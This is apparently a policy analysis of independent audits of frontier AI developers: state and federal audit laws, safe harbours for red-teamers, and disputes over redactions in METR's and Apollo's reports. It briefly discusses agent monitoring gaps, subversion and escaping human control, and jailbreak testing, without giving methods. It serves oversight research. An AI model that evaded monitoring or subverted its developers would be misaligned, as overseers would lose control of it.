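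The Commerce Department could order an extra assessment at any time, including after a serious incident. Auditors investigating an incident like the attack on Hugging Face would then have a legal right to the staff, systems and records they needed, instead of depending on what the developer chose to offer.

Very large developers would have to tell the auditor in writing what they have done, or intend to do, about each report's recommendations. The auditor would have seven days to give an opinion on whether this is enough, and the developer would have to send a report including that opinion to the Commerce Department within 30 days of receiving the findings. Failing to reply would carry the same daily penalty as refusing access. Replying on time with an inadequate plan would not be a violation under the bill. But if the auditor found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to notify the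 Commerce secretary within 72 hours, and the secretary could suspend or restrict the model.

The department could take away an auditor's licence if models the auditor had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless the auditor had identified the fault and recommended a sufficient fix. This would give auditors a strong reason to report problems, which would partly offset their dependence on the developers who choose and pay them. The bill would also protect licensed auditors from lawsuits over catastrophic harm, except for deaths and serious injuries caused by wilful misconduct. Few small nonprofits would accept this work if one missed flaw could bankrupt them, but the protection also gives auditors less reason to be careful.

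The duty to hire a licensed auditor depends on the department, because it begins a year after the department first licenses one with room for a client. If the department licensed nobody, the duty would never begin. The bill also gives officials the power to raise the size thresholds by regulation, but not to lower them. The sponsors seem unsure that there will be enough auditors, since the bill calls for a yearly report on how many hold licences, whether they can meet demand and what keeps others out.

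### Arguments over state and federal rules

Supporters of the state laws say companies should not be the only ones checking their own safety claims. State senator Edly-Allen, who sponsored SB 315, wants safeguards in place "before a preventable catastrophe occurs", according to the Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen’s landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*. The law firm Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the act as a shift from relying on developers' own reports to independent verification.

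The usual objection to state laws is that companies must follow different rules in each state. Lawyers who advise businesses disagree about how serious this is. Levi and colleagues call these laws an emerging patchwork, while Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the laws of California, New York and Illinois are similar enough to form a national standard in practice. For audits, the second view is more convincing for now. Only Illinois requires them, and a developer normally has one framework for all its models, so an Illinois audit would examine practices that affect users everywhere. The patchwork would become a burden if several states required separate audits with different rules on access.

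Federal politicians have tried to override state AI laws. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on such laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the laws in Illinois, California and New York stand unless Congress overrides them or a court strikes them down.

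The Illinois act provides for a federal law that leaves the state act in force. If federal rules require audits and incident reports at least as strict as the state's, the Illinois agency can designate them, and a developer can then comply with the state act by following the federal rules. The FRONTIER Act's yearly audit is similar enough to the Illinois one that it might well qualify. This would spare developers a second audit without removing the requirement in states that have one. A federal law that overrode state laws and required only disclosure would leave auditors with less guaranteed access than they have now.

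The FRONTIER Act grew out of a much longer draft, the Great American AI Act, which also included a form of third-party audit. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) reports that several members of both parties supported the 269-page draft, but that the House Democratic Commission on AI opposed it within hours of its release. Even if members of both parties support auditing, a bill that includes it alongside other measures may still fail to win a majority.

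### Protection for researchers who test without an invitation

All these measures concern auditors whom the developer has hired. Many researchers test public models without the developer's permission, and they take a legal risk. Developers' terms of service often forbid attempts to get around safeguards, which researchers have to do to test them. The developer can close the researcher's account. It could also sue, perhaps under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, or the section of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act that forbids breaking digital locks.

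In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) asked developers to make two commitments to reduce this risk. The first is a legal safe harbour, a promise not to sue people who research safety in good faith and follow accepted rules for disclosing flaws. The second is a technical safe harbour, a promise not to suspend those people's accounts for their research. Without the second, a researcher who is safe from lawsuits can still lose access to the model in the middle of a study.

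One difficulty is that a criminal looking for help with a weapon may send the same prompts as a researcher, and can claim to be a researcher. Longpre and colleagues suggested letting trusted outside bodies, such as universities, vet researchers in advance, or giving suspended researchers an independent appeal. Either would leave the decision only partly to the developer. Vetting would work better for established academics than for an amateur who stumbles on a flaw, so an appeal is useful even where vetting exists.

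Adoption has been limited and mostly voluntary. In October 2024, US copyright officials declined to exempt AI safety research from the ban on breaking digital locks, partly because they thought the obstacles came from companies' control over their own platforms. In January 2026 HackerOne, which connects businesses with security researchers, published standard safe harbour terms for AI testing. The terms bind only companies that adopt them, which agree to treat good-faith research as authorised, not to take legal action over it, and to relax terms of service that would otherwise forbid it. The Illinois act protects a developer's own safety staff when they report dangers, but not outsiders who test its models.

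Even a safe harbour written into law would only stop the developer from acting against researchers, without giving them a right of access. A protected researcher could try thousands of prompts on a public chatbot and publish the failures, but could not demand the model's activations, the internal version without safeguards or the logs from the research cluster. The developer could also withdraw the model from sale the next day. Lawmakers can give outsiders a right to information, as the EU's Digital Services Act does by letting approved researchers demand certain data from very large online platforms.

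Safe harbours are still worth having alongside audit laws because they protect people the developer did not choose. An auditor who hopes to be rehired has a reason to be lenient that a researcher with an ordinary account and legal protection does not share.

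## Who controls what an audit report says

Unlike a researcher who tests a public model from an ordinary account, an auditor who has read a developer's internal records usually can't publish whatever they find. Much of the evidence is confidential, and the contract gives the developer some say over the report. This say is often called "editorial control", a term that covers four powers with very different effects on readers.

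### Comments, corrections, redactions and approval

Suppose an auditor finds the monitoring gap from the earlier example and writes in a draft: "The company's claim to monitor all its agents is false. The software does not cover one research cluster, where a third of the agents run."

If the developer has a right to comment, it reads the draft and comments on it, and the auditor decides what to change. The developer might argue that "incomplete" is fairer than "false", or that the finding belongs after the pages on what the monitoring does well. Neither change removes a fact, but a hurried reader could conclude that the monitoring is mostly fine. METR and Redwood Research edited the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their Hugging Face report after feedback from OpenAI, according to Reuters. OpenAI also redacted non-public information, and the investigators said they had removed nothing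 else that mattered to their conclusions.

A right to correct facts obliges the auditor to fix errors that the developer can demonstrate, such as a report saying that the cluster runs a third of the agents when it runs a quarter. But the developer might also claim that it is a factual error to call the cluster unmonitored, because engineers there read a few transcripts each week. That is a disagreement about what counts as monitoring, so the auditor needs to have the final say on what is an error.

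A redaction right lets the developer remove specified kinds of confidential information. Here the developer might remove the words about the cluster and the share of agents. Readers would still learn that the claim is false, but not whether the gap affects a third of the agents or one in a thousand.

A developer with an approval right can block publication of all or part of a report. If it commissions ten reviews and approves only the seven favourable ones, the public sees seven good reviews and doesn't know the other three exist. The developer may not need to refuse, because an auditor who expects a refusal can soften the finding beforehand.

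A developer's right to redact confidential information from an audit report can amount to a right to approve the report, depending on how broadly the contract defines "confidential". Nearly everything an auditor learns inside a company is non-public. If the developer may redact anything non-public, it can remove the evidence for the auditor's conclusion, and if the conclusion also counts as non-public, it can remove that too.

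Many agreements let the auditor disclose that the developer redacted parts of the report. This disclosure is more useful if the auditor can also say that a finding depended on the redacted text, but readers still can't check the finding. For example, a reader who suspects that the auditor misread the monitoring logs can't confirm this if the developer removed the passage about the logs, even when the report notes the removal.

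### The dispute of October 2026

In September 2026, Dario Amodei wrote that developers should have no "editorial control" over the key findings of outside evaluators, and OpenAI soon endorsed "editorial independence" for assessors. But two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that, as of 5 October, both companies were still seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators published. The companies feared that findings could reveal trade secrets and that staff embedded at one company could take what they learned to another. One person said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed by 8 October.

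Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said the account did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, criteria, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it was not seeking the right to approve the full text of reports. It said that its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

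The companies denied less in these replies than it may seem. Anthropic confirmed that it wanted the right to approve newcomers, and OpenAI ruled out approval of the full text but kept power over any part that counts as confidential. Reuters also saw a contract that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Technology companies routinely put such terms in contracts with the firms they work with, but the terms do more damage in an audit because an auditor's job, unlike a software supplier's, includes telling the public what it saw.

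Reuters' sources were anonymous and the companies' positions changed within days, so the episode is better evidence of their initial positions than of their final ones. Another person who knew of past dealings with the developers told Reuters that information a company regards as crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to judging a model's risk. An agreement that promises to protect both audit findings and company secrets still needs a rule for which takes priority when the same information is both.

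### The terms of the 2026 agreements

METR had already worked under a compromise for its May 2026 report on the AI agents that four developers use internally. Each company had to approve the release of its non-public evidence, but none had editorial control, so they could not rewrite METR's judgement.

The agreements that followed in the autumn range from requiring the developer's full approval of a report to allowing fairly narrow redactions. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* gives the terms for Anthropic's three tiers, and Mowshowitz quotes Apollo Research's summary of its terms with OpenAI. The table also includes the terms of METR's November assessment of Anthropic, which came from a separate arrangement. A dash means the published accounts give no term.

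| | Who decides whether to publish | What the developer may remove | What the auditor may say about removals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first tier | Anthropic | Anything, since it can withhold approval | – |
| Anthropic, second and third tiers | The evaluator | Narrowly defined information | May publicly challenge a redaction without revealing the content |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Apollo | Confidential information, including evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | May explain how redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them |
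| METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic | METR | Any non-public information | May disclose that Anthropic made redactions and whether findings depended on them |

First-tier evaluators who are new to Anthropic's models may well make mistakes, but a right to correct factual errors would be enough to deal with those. A right to approve publication also lets Anthropic block findings that are correct but embarrassing. Approval does not always prevent publication, since SecureBio, a first-tier evaluator, has already published a pilot review of an earlier Anthropic risk report. Readers of any first-tier review should still know that Anthropic had to agree to its release.

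For the upper tiers, control over the report depends largely on what Anthropic may redact. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* describes the categories as narrow and fixed in advance, and UA.News says they include customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture. METR's embedded team generally can't see any of these, so if the list ended there, Anthropic would have very little to redact. But the list may well be longer. Anthropic also describes information about computing power and training as commercially sensitive, and a category covering all of it would let the company redact most of the evidence about how quickly its models are improving.

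METR can say publicly that a redaction was unjustified. This could embarrass Anthropic, but METR may be as reluctant to contest redactions here as it was in its study of the four developers.

Apollo will publish two reports on OpenAI. One will cover whether training rewarded models for subversion, and the other will cover evaluations, internal use and whether OpenAI could detect subversion. Each will list the questions that Apollo could not assess. Apollo's summary says that OpenAI "may request" redactions, which leaves it unclear whether Apollo can refuse them.

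OpenAI's agreement also has an unusual rule that Apollo cannot publish information from conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

This rule is reasonable in that an engineer may be wrong, out of date or repeating rumour, but it gives the company a say over testimony that could contradict the company. If an engineer tells Apollo that the monitoring software misses a cluster, Apollo can look for the gap in the logs and publish what it finds. Without suitable logs, it has to ask OpenAI to confirm the engineer's account, which reveals to OpenAI that somebody has talked. A published note that OpenAI declined to attest to a statement about monitoring would at least alert careful readers, but they still wouldn't know what the engineer said.

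### METR's assessment of AI research at Anthropic

The most informative test of a redaction right so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). From 12 August to 29 October, METR staff studied how much Anthropic's AI was speeding up the company's development of new AI. This matters because dangerous abilities could appear suddenly if each generation of models greatly accelerates work on the next. Anthropic gave METR training data and benchmark scores for unreleased models, its forecasts for future models, and interviews with employees.

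Anthropic did not stop METR from publishing its main conclusions, although they were awkward for a company whose chief executive had just called for slower progress. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that since October 2025, scores for Anthropic's models on a combined index of benchmarks had grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training was not the cause, and it attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Employees using the most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive on average, although METR drew this figure from informal polls and interviews.

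Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. For example, METR reported seeing no sign of significant bottlenecks that would prevent further progress, but Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis of various bottlenecks. Someone who expects a shortage of computing power to slow Anthropic down can't see whether or how METR considered that possibility. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* adds that the redactions limited how METR could communicate its more detailed estimates.

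Much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very unsure how to combine it. Hiding evidence matters more when the evidence is ambiguous, because the conclusion then depends heavily on who weighs it. METR wrote that the public would find it hard to judge the evidence, reconcile it with other sources and reach its own view, and would have to rely on METR's judgement far more than is ideal. METR published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss, but some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they hid.

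METR calls the standard it missed "evidence transparency". Cotra (2026) had argued for it six weeks earlier in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, speaking for herself and not for METR. She wrote that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and that developers' claims about this are too vague to verify cleanly. She expects that outside scientists will generally have to trust that evaluators aren't lying, but she wants those scientists to be able to form their own views on the difficult judgements. Publishing the evidence also helps others tell good evaluators from bad ones, since a high-level verdict looks much the same whether the investigation was thorough or friendly. She accepts that evaluators can't publish everything. The Hugging Face report, for instance, described the investigators' methods but didn't include their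 prompts or code.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that redacting "a lot" made METR's work harder to check. But he said that details of what was driving the speedup were commercially sensitive, and that publishing them risked giving others a "roadmap" for going faster, which would worsen the risks that concerned METR. He thought Anthropic had made the right decision, though it was still weighing the pros and cons, and he promised the company would publish its own analysis.

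The second reason is a strong one. If some way of using AI agents has doubled the pace of Anthropic's research, publishing the method would probably help every rival do the same. But this reason conflicts with part of Cotra's case, because she wants developers to learn about each other's practices in enough detail to copy them. The two positions are easier to reconcile if the rule depends on what others would copy, since everyone gains when a rival copies a better way of monitoring agents, but not necessarily when it copies a faster way of building them. However, the commercial reason and the safety reason justify the same redactions, so readers can't tell how much Anthropic would have withheld for safety alone, and the company was preparing to sell shares to the public that month.

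Even so, an informed reader could use the published part to challenge the company. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, compared that part with the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in Anthropic's safety policy. The threshold requires progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause. Anthropic had told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and Cotra concluded that it probably already had. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted report, so she could not know whether the redacted evidence would strengthen or undermine her conclusion.

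### When the developer edits its own report

Developers also redact the risk reports they write themselves. An auditor who has read both the unredacted and public versions can tell readers whether the public one is misleading, and METR did this for Anthropic's August 2026 risk report.

According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic wrote in the public version of its report that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic was less certain. It gave a central estimate just below two, which it thought was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

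Anthropic's public sentence matched its central estimate, so it was not false, but a reader would not have guessed how close the company thought it was to the figure in its policy. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low, but judged it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Without access to the private version, METR would have had far less basis for questioning the public wording.

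### What a fair rule would require

When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6, it assessed the company's redactions on four criteria, including their general nature and scope and whether METR agreed with Anthropic's public reasons for them. METR could do this because Anthropic had shared the unredacted report. In an October 2025 review, METR had found the redactions in Anthropic's pilot report justified on balance and accurately indicated.

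The November assessment only partly met these standards. METR described every redaction that was important to its conclusions, so readers know roughly where the gaps are. But the scope for redaction was very wide, since Anthropic could remove anything non-public, and it redacted most of the best evidence. Anthropic justified the redactions in one general sentence, as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers", which doesn't show whether each removal was necessary.

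A rule about redactions also doesn't cover information the developer never put in the report. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), on Anthropic's February report, found no specific redactions to comment on. But Anthropic's report relied substantially on internal test suites, internal monitoring for signs of acceleration and a staff survey, and only summarized the results. METR did not review whether leaving out the rest was appropriate. A developer can reduce visible redactions by writing a vaguer report, so an auditor should also be able to comment on important omissions.

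A fair rule would first bar the developer from changing or removing the finding or the auditor's stated confidence in it. The contract would list the categories of information that the developer may redact, and "non-public information" would not be one of them. For each redaction, the developer would have to say whether it was protecting public safety, someone's privacy or a commercial secret. A commercial secret would usually justify making a passage less precise, not deleting it. For instance, if Anthropic doesn't want rivals to know that a particular training method produced 40 per cent of a speedup, METR could write that a single method accounted for between a quarter and a half of it. Readers would see that the speedup depended heavily on one method, but competitors wouldn't learn which one.

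The developer would also need a deadline for redactions. Reuters reports that METR's October 2026 proposal included timely publication. A developer that spends four months considering redactions can do nearly as much harm as one with a veto, because by then it may have replaced the model the report describes.

The two sides will sometimes disagree about whether a passage fits a category, and the 2026 agreements do not appear to name anyone to settle this. The developer removes the passage and the auditor may complain, but readers can't tell who is right. A second evaluator could read the redacted passages and report whether they support METR's conclusion. That would require an exception to Anthropic's security rules, since according to Clubic even METR researchers who work with the company on other projects can't see the embedded team's material. The second review would also address only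 whether METR was right, not whether Anthropic should have published more.

The contract could name an arbitrator for this before the audit begins, such as a retired judge with a technical adviser whom both sides accept. A government overseer could also serve, and would not depend on either side for future work. Either way, one or two more people would learn the secret, but this adds little risk when a whole team of auditors already knows it. The arbitrator should give the developer the benefit of the doubt when publication might help someone build a weapon or break into a system. When the harm is only commercial, the developer should have to show what a competitor could do with the passage. If it can't do so by the deadline, the auditor's wording should stand.

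## How publishing audit reports puts pressure on developers

Once the auditor and the developer have settled what a report may say, publishing it is the simplest way to make its findings matter. Publication doesn't need a regulator or a new law, and it is the main pressure that METR can put on Anthropic. The argument that it works has four premises:

1. The report reaches people who can act on it, such as customers, investors, staff, courts or legislators.
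2. They understand it well enough to see what is wrong.
3. They can impose a cost on the developer.
4. The developer corrects the fault to avoid that cost.

If any of these is false, the developer can publish the report and carry on as before. Suppose an auditor reports the unmonitored research cluster from the earlier example. Customers may hear about it, but the gap does not make the chatbot they pay for any worse, so few will cancel. Investors will care if they expect a lawsuit or a lost contract. The developer's own staff probably understand the finding best, and some may threaten to leave. A court could treat the report as evidence that the company knew about the gap, which would matter if an agent on that cluster later caused harm. Legislators can hold hearings or change the law, but slowly. Even if the developer fears all of them, it may find it cheaper to delete its promise to monitor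 every agent than to extend the monitoring software.

Researchers have little direct evidence on how published audits affect frontier developers. Most of what they know comes from face analysis software, where publishing audits seems to have worked well, and automated hiring, where it mostly did not.

### The companies named in Gender Shades

In May 2017, the researchers Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested programs sold by IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii that guess a person's gender from a photograph. They used photographs of members of parliament, balanced by gender and skin colour, and all three programs made many more mistakes on women with darker skin. On 19 December 2017, they sent the companies the results with the company names removed. In February 2018, they published the audit as *Gender Shades* with the companies named, and the *New York Times* covered it.

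*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test in August 2018 to find out what publication had changed. It added Amazon and Kairos, two companies that *Gender Shades* had not named. The table gives the percentage of faces that each program misclassified, and the gap in percentage points between the groups with the highest and lowest error rates.

| Company | Named in *Gender Shades* | Error, May 2017 | Error, August 2018 | Gap, May 2017 | Gap, August 2018 |
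|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Yes | 12.1 | 4.4 | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Microsoft | Yes | 6.2 | 0.5 | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Megvii | Yes | 9.9 | 1.6 | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| Amazon | No | – | 8.7 | – | 31.4 |
| Kairos | No | – | 6.6 | – | 22.5 |

All three named companies had released new versions. Their error rates for women with darker skin fell by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points, and IBM and Microsoft referred to *Gender Shades* when they announced the updates. Amazon's program misclassified nearly a third of the women with darker skin but none of the men with lighter skin.

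The comparison is suggestive, but it was not a controlled experiment. Nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so they may have started out worse and improved just as fast as the named companies. The named companies were also not chosen at random. Raji and Buolamwini picked Kairos partly because it had responded publicly to *Gender Shades*, so the publicity had reached it too. And the named companies received private notice, bad press and pressure from named competitors within a few months, so it is impossible to tell which of these led them to improve.

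The companies may also have improved mainly on this kind of test. The published paper described the test in enough detail for others to rebuild it. On its own version, IBM reported an error rate of 3.46 per cent for women with darker skin, counting only the answers in which its program was at least 99 per cent confident. The follow-up audit found an error rate of 16.97 per cent for the same group.

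Still, all four premises look plausible here. The finding fits in one sentence, so reporters could explain it and readers could understand it. Most customers were businesses building their own software, and they could switch to a rival. The companies could fix the fault within months, apparently by training on more varied photographs. Other people could also use the published findings. Amazon shareholders cited *Gender Shades* when they asked the company to stop selling face recognition to the police, although Amazon did not suspend those sales until June 2020, amid large protests over racial equality.

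Anyone could buy access to these programs and retest them, so a company that falsely claimed a fix risked being caught. Outsiders can't test a frontier developer's internal monitoring this way. If the developer announces that its monitoring software now covers the cluster, readers can't confirm it unless an auditor returns to check.

### Compulsory publication in New York City

New York City's hiring-audit law, Local Law 144, took effect in July 2023. An employer that uses certain automated tools to choose among job applicants must have an independent auditor test the tool every year for racial and sex bias. The employer must post a summary of the results on its website and tell applicants that it uses the tool.

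The main figure in each audit is the impact ratio, the rate at which the tool selects people from one group divided by the highest rate for any group. If the tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's impact ratio is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. As a rule of thumb, federal agencies have treated ratios below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination. The city's law sets no minimum, so an employer may use a tool with a ratio of 0.3 as long as it publishes the figure and breaks no other law. The audit's effect therefore depends almost entirely on how readers react.

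Very few employers published anything. In September 2023, Fleischer-Black could find audit results from only five companies (*NYC AI Audit Law*). *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) describes a much larger search, in which 155 students looked through the websites of 391 employers as a determined job seeker might, for up to 30 minutes each. The students' searches and employers' replies turned up 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 had posted an audit. The sample came largely from companies that hire Cornell University graduates, so the rate may differ for other jobs, such as warehouse or restaurant work.

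Wright and colleagues attribute much of this to the discretion the law gives employers. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on the tool's score alone, gives the score more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions. Two employers can therefore use identical software and have different duties, depending on how each describes its hiring meetings. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Reid Skibell, a lawyer quoted by Law360, said employers could "unilaterally opt out" by deciding this for themselves.

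### Why outsiders can't tell compliance from evasion

If nobody can find an employer's audit report, the employer might not use such a tool, or might use one in a way the law does not cover. It might not have heard of the law, or might still be looking for an auditor. It might have posted the report somewhere hard to find, or received a bad result and hidden it. The public cannot distinguish these cases, so it cannot tell whether a missing report breaks the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". They could count the employers that had complied but could not calculate a compliance rate, because nobody knows how many employers the law covers.

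This undermines the first step of the argument for publication, because readers can't put pressure on an employer when they don't know that it is required to publish a report. An employer that publishes a mediocre result also attracts questions that competitors that publish nothing avoid.

Some employers appear to have hidden bad results. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8, although people in the auditing business had said in interviews that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that level. Several auditors also had clients who paid for an audit of a tool covered by the law and then declined to post the audit. One employer had taken down a report with low ratios for two groups before the study began, and did not reply when the researchers asked about it.

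A later and larger collection of audits makes the pattern less clear. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) found 116 audits published by early November 2024, and 53 per cent of them included at least one ratio below 0.8. Both findings can be right, because an audit may contain dozens of ratios and is counted if even one is low. But many employers were evidently willing to publish a figure that a cautious lawyer might have wanted to withhold.

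New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied on complaints to enforce the city's AI hiring law, but the job applicants best placed to complain often didn't know that a tool had scored them. A regulator with the power to inspect employers could have found out which ones were hiding something, and what it was. The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and called its enforcement "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the department had examined 32 published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same documents. The staff also made test calls to the city's helpline, and 75 per cent of those about hiring tools never reached the department. The department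 has since agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

Publication helped in one respect, because the Comptroller's staff could check the department's work against public documents. But by then the law had been in force for more than two years. Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 experts and practitioners for *Auditing Work* and concluded that the law had failed to create an effective auditing regime.

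The Illinois act for frontier developers should avoid the worst of this problem. It covers companies above fixed thresholds of computing power and revenue, so a developer can't avoid coverage by changing how it describes its use of models. Outsiders can only estimate the computing power behind a model, but few would doubt that the act covers OpenAI or Google, and people would notice if either's report were missing. Readers could still have trouble telling whether a report lacks detail because the audit was superficial or because the report was heavily redacted.

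### What readers could do with the reports

The reports that employers did publish were hard to use. The students often gave up after clicking through 17 to 19 pages of a website, and they struggled to distinguish hiring audits from privacy notices, diversity statements and financial reports. Wright and colleagues judged that none of the reports explained enough to help an applicant decide whether to apply. The law does not require a report to say that a lower ratio means a more discriminatory result. Applicants also could not compare the tool with the human recruiters who might otherwise read their applications, because employers do not have to publish anything about those recruiters.

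An applicant who understood the report could do little except apply elsewhere. The law doesn't let applicants sue, and an employer that receives thousands of applications is unlikely to notice if a few people don't apply. The customers of the companies audited in *Gender Shades* had much more power.

Expert readers had a different problem, which was that the figures concealed a lot of uncertainty. In 83 per cent of the audits, race or sex was missing for some applicants. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter. If n people are known to belong to a group, the tool selected s of them, and x applicants are unclassified, then the group's true selection rate lies in this range:

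s/(n + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (s + x)/(n + x)

The lower end applies if every unclassified applicant belonged to the group and the tool rejected them all, and the upper end applies if they all belonged to the group and the tool selected them all. In the earlier example, 25 unclassified applicants would put the women's rate between 40/125 = 0.32 and 65/125 = 0.52. Dividing by the men's rate of 0.5 gives an impact ratio between 0.64 and 1.04, so the reported 0.8 is consistent with either serious bias or none.

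On this calculation, 70 per cent of the published ratios could really have been below 0.8. The calculation assumes that the missing applicants all belong to one group, which Gerchick and colleagues accept is unlikely. When they assumed instead that the missing applicants resembled the known ones, the figure fell to 28 per cent.

Some audits gave no useful information about the employer. The law lets an employer rely on data pooled from other companies that use the same tool, and readers often couldn't tell how much of that data, if any, came from the employer. When there was too little real data, auditors could use test data, and at least one audit used randomly generated scores.

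### Publishing evidence as well as verdicts

The New York auditors had a standard formula, but none exists for the risk of losing control of an AI system, so Cotra wants auditors to publish their evidence as well as their verdicts. She thinks people are too quick to talk about "verifying" developers' safety claims, because no developer has made public claims that cover all the important questions about this risk. She would rather have developers and outside investigators produce far more concrete evidence by forming hypotheses about what could go wrong and looking for creative ways to test them.

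Cotra wants the evidence to be public partly because legal and social barriers make it hard for researchers at rival developers to share technical details privately, and arranging such sharing has proved very difficult. Publication also brings in scientists who don't work for a developer. A catastrophe would harm them as much as anyone, but they gain much less from moving fast than a developer's employees do, so Cotra expects that standards written with their help would strike a different balance between safety and speed.

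Unlike the usual case for publication, this argument depends on a few hundred specialist readers, who can understand the evidence but can't put much pressure on anyone by themselves. They would gain influence later if they agreed on what good monitoring requires and customers, courts or legislators began to treat that as the standard. A developer that fell short would then find it harder to claim that nobody knew better.

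Cotra's argument is most persuasive for questions that require difficult judgement, such as how much AI has accelerated a company's research. To judge a finding about whether monitoring software covers every cluster, a reader needs to know what the auditor checked but hardly needs the logs. Her argument should also weaken as the science matures. Financial auditors publish a short opinion and keep their working papers private, and investors accept this largely because accounting has settled rules. AI has no similar rules yet, so an unexplained verdict deserves less trust.

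A frontier audit needs a plain conclusion for customers and legislators, along with enough evidence for specialists to dispute it. The New York audits consisted largely of tables that most readers couldn't understand. Writing up both the conclusion and the evidence takes time that a small team could spend investigating.

### Objections to publication

The most serious objection is that publicity discourages developers from looking for faults, since a company that never finds a problem has nothing embarrassing to publish. Employers in New York had a strong incentive not to audit. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum fine for ignoring the city's law at $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year. A federal discrimination case or a private lawsuit could cost far more, and a published audit contains the figures that the other side would want. The researchers suggest that a company's lawyers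 might therefore advise it to break the city's law.

One response is to make the search for faults compulsory, with rules on coverage that the company can't reinterpret, so that failing to look is a violation. This works better for a yearly audit than for the everyday curiosity of a developer's own engineers, who find many faults that no law required them to look for. Another response is a safe harbour, which would shield a company from some liability for what it publishes. Wright and colleagues note that no federal body had offered one for audits under the city's law. A broad safe harbour would remove much of the pressure that publication is supposed to create, and people harmed by a tool could lose their claims. A narrower one could spare the company extra fines for faults it reported while leaving those people free to sue.

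Outsiders can also look for faults themselves, as Buolamwini and Gebru did without asking permission, but this works much less well for faults that only an auditor inside the company can see.

Publication can also help people misuse a model. A report that explains how to get past a model's safeguards is useful to criminals, and one that names an unmonitored cluster is useful to anyone who has broken into the company's network. This risk justifies leaving out the method, or waiting to publish until the developer has had time to fix the fault. The companies audited in *Gender Shades* had about seven weeks' notice before publication. The risk seldom justifies concealing that a fault exists or how serious it is, and a fault that the developer has already fixed is usually safe to describe.

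The last objection is that publication rewards bland reports. If one developer publishes a frank audit and another publishes a vague one, readers may conclude that the frank developer is more dangerous. Gerchick and colleagues found something close to this in New York. One auditor stated whether each tool had "passed" its standards, and the researchers found no published audit in which it reported a failure, even though some of its audits lacked race or sex data for the vast majority of applicants. Another audit, based only on test data, displayed its results on an all-green dashboard.

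A fixed format for audit reports would make it harder for developers to look better by disclosing less. Gerchick and colleagues want employers to send every audit to the enforcement agency, which would publish them all in one place. They also want old reports to stay available, because they found employers and auditors replacing each report with the next one. For frontier AI, a format could require every report to say what the auditor examined, what the developer withheld and which claims the auditor could not confirm. Auditors could also put the same questions to several developers at once and publish the answers together, as *Gender Shades* did with its three companies.

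## Reporting findings to a government overseer

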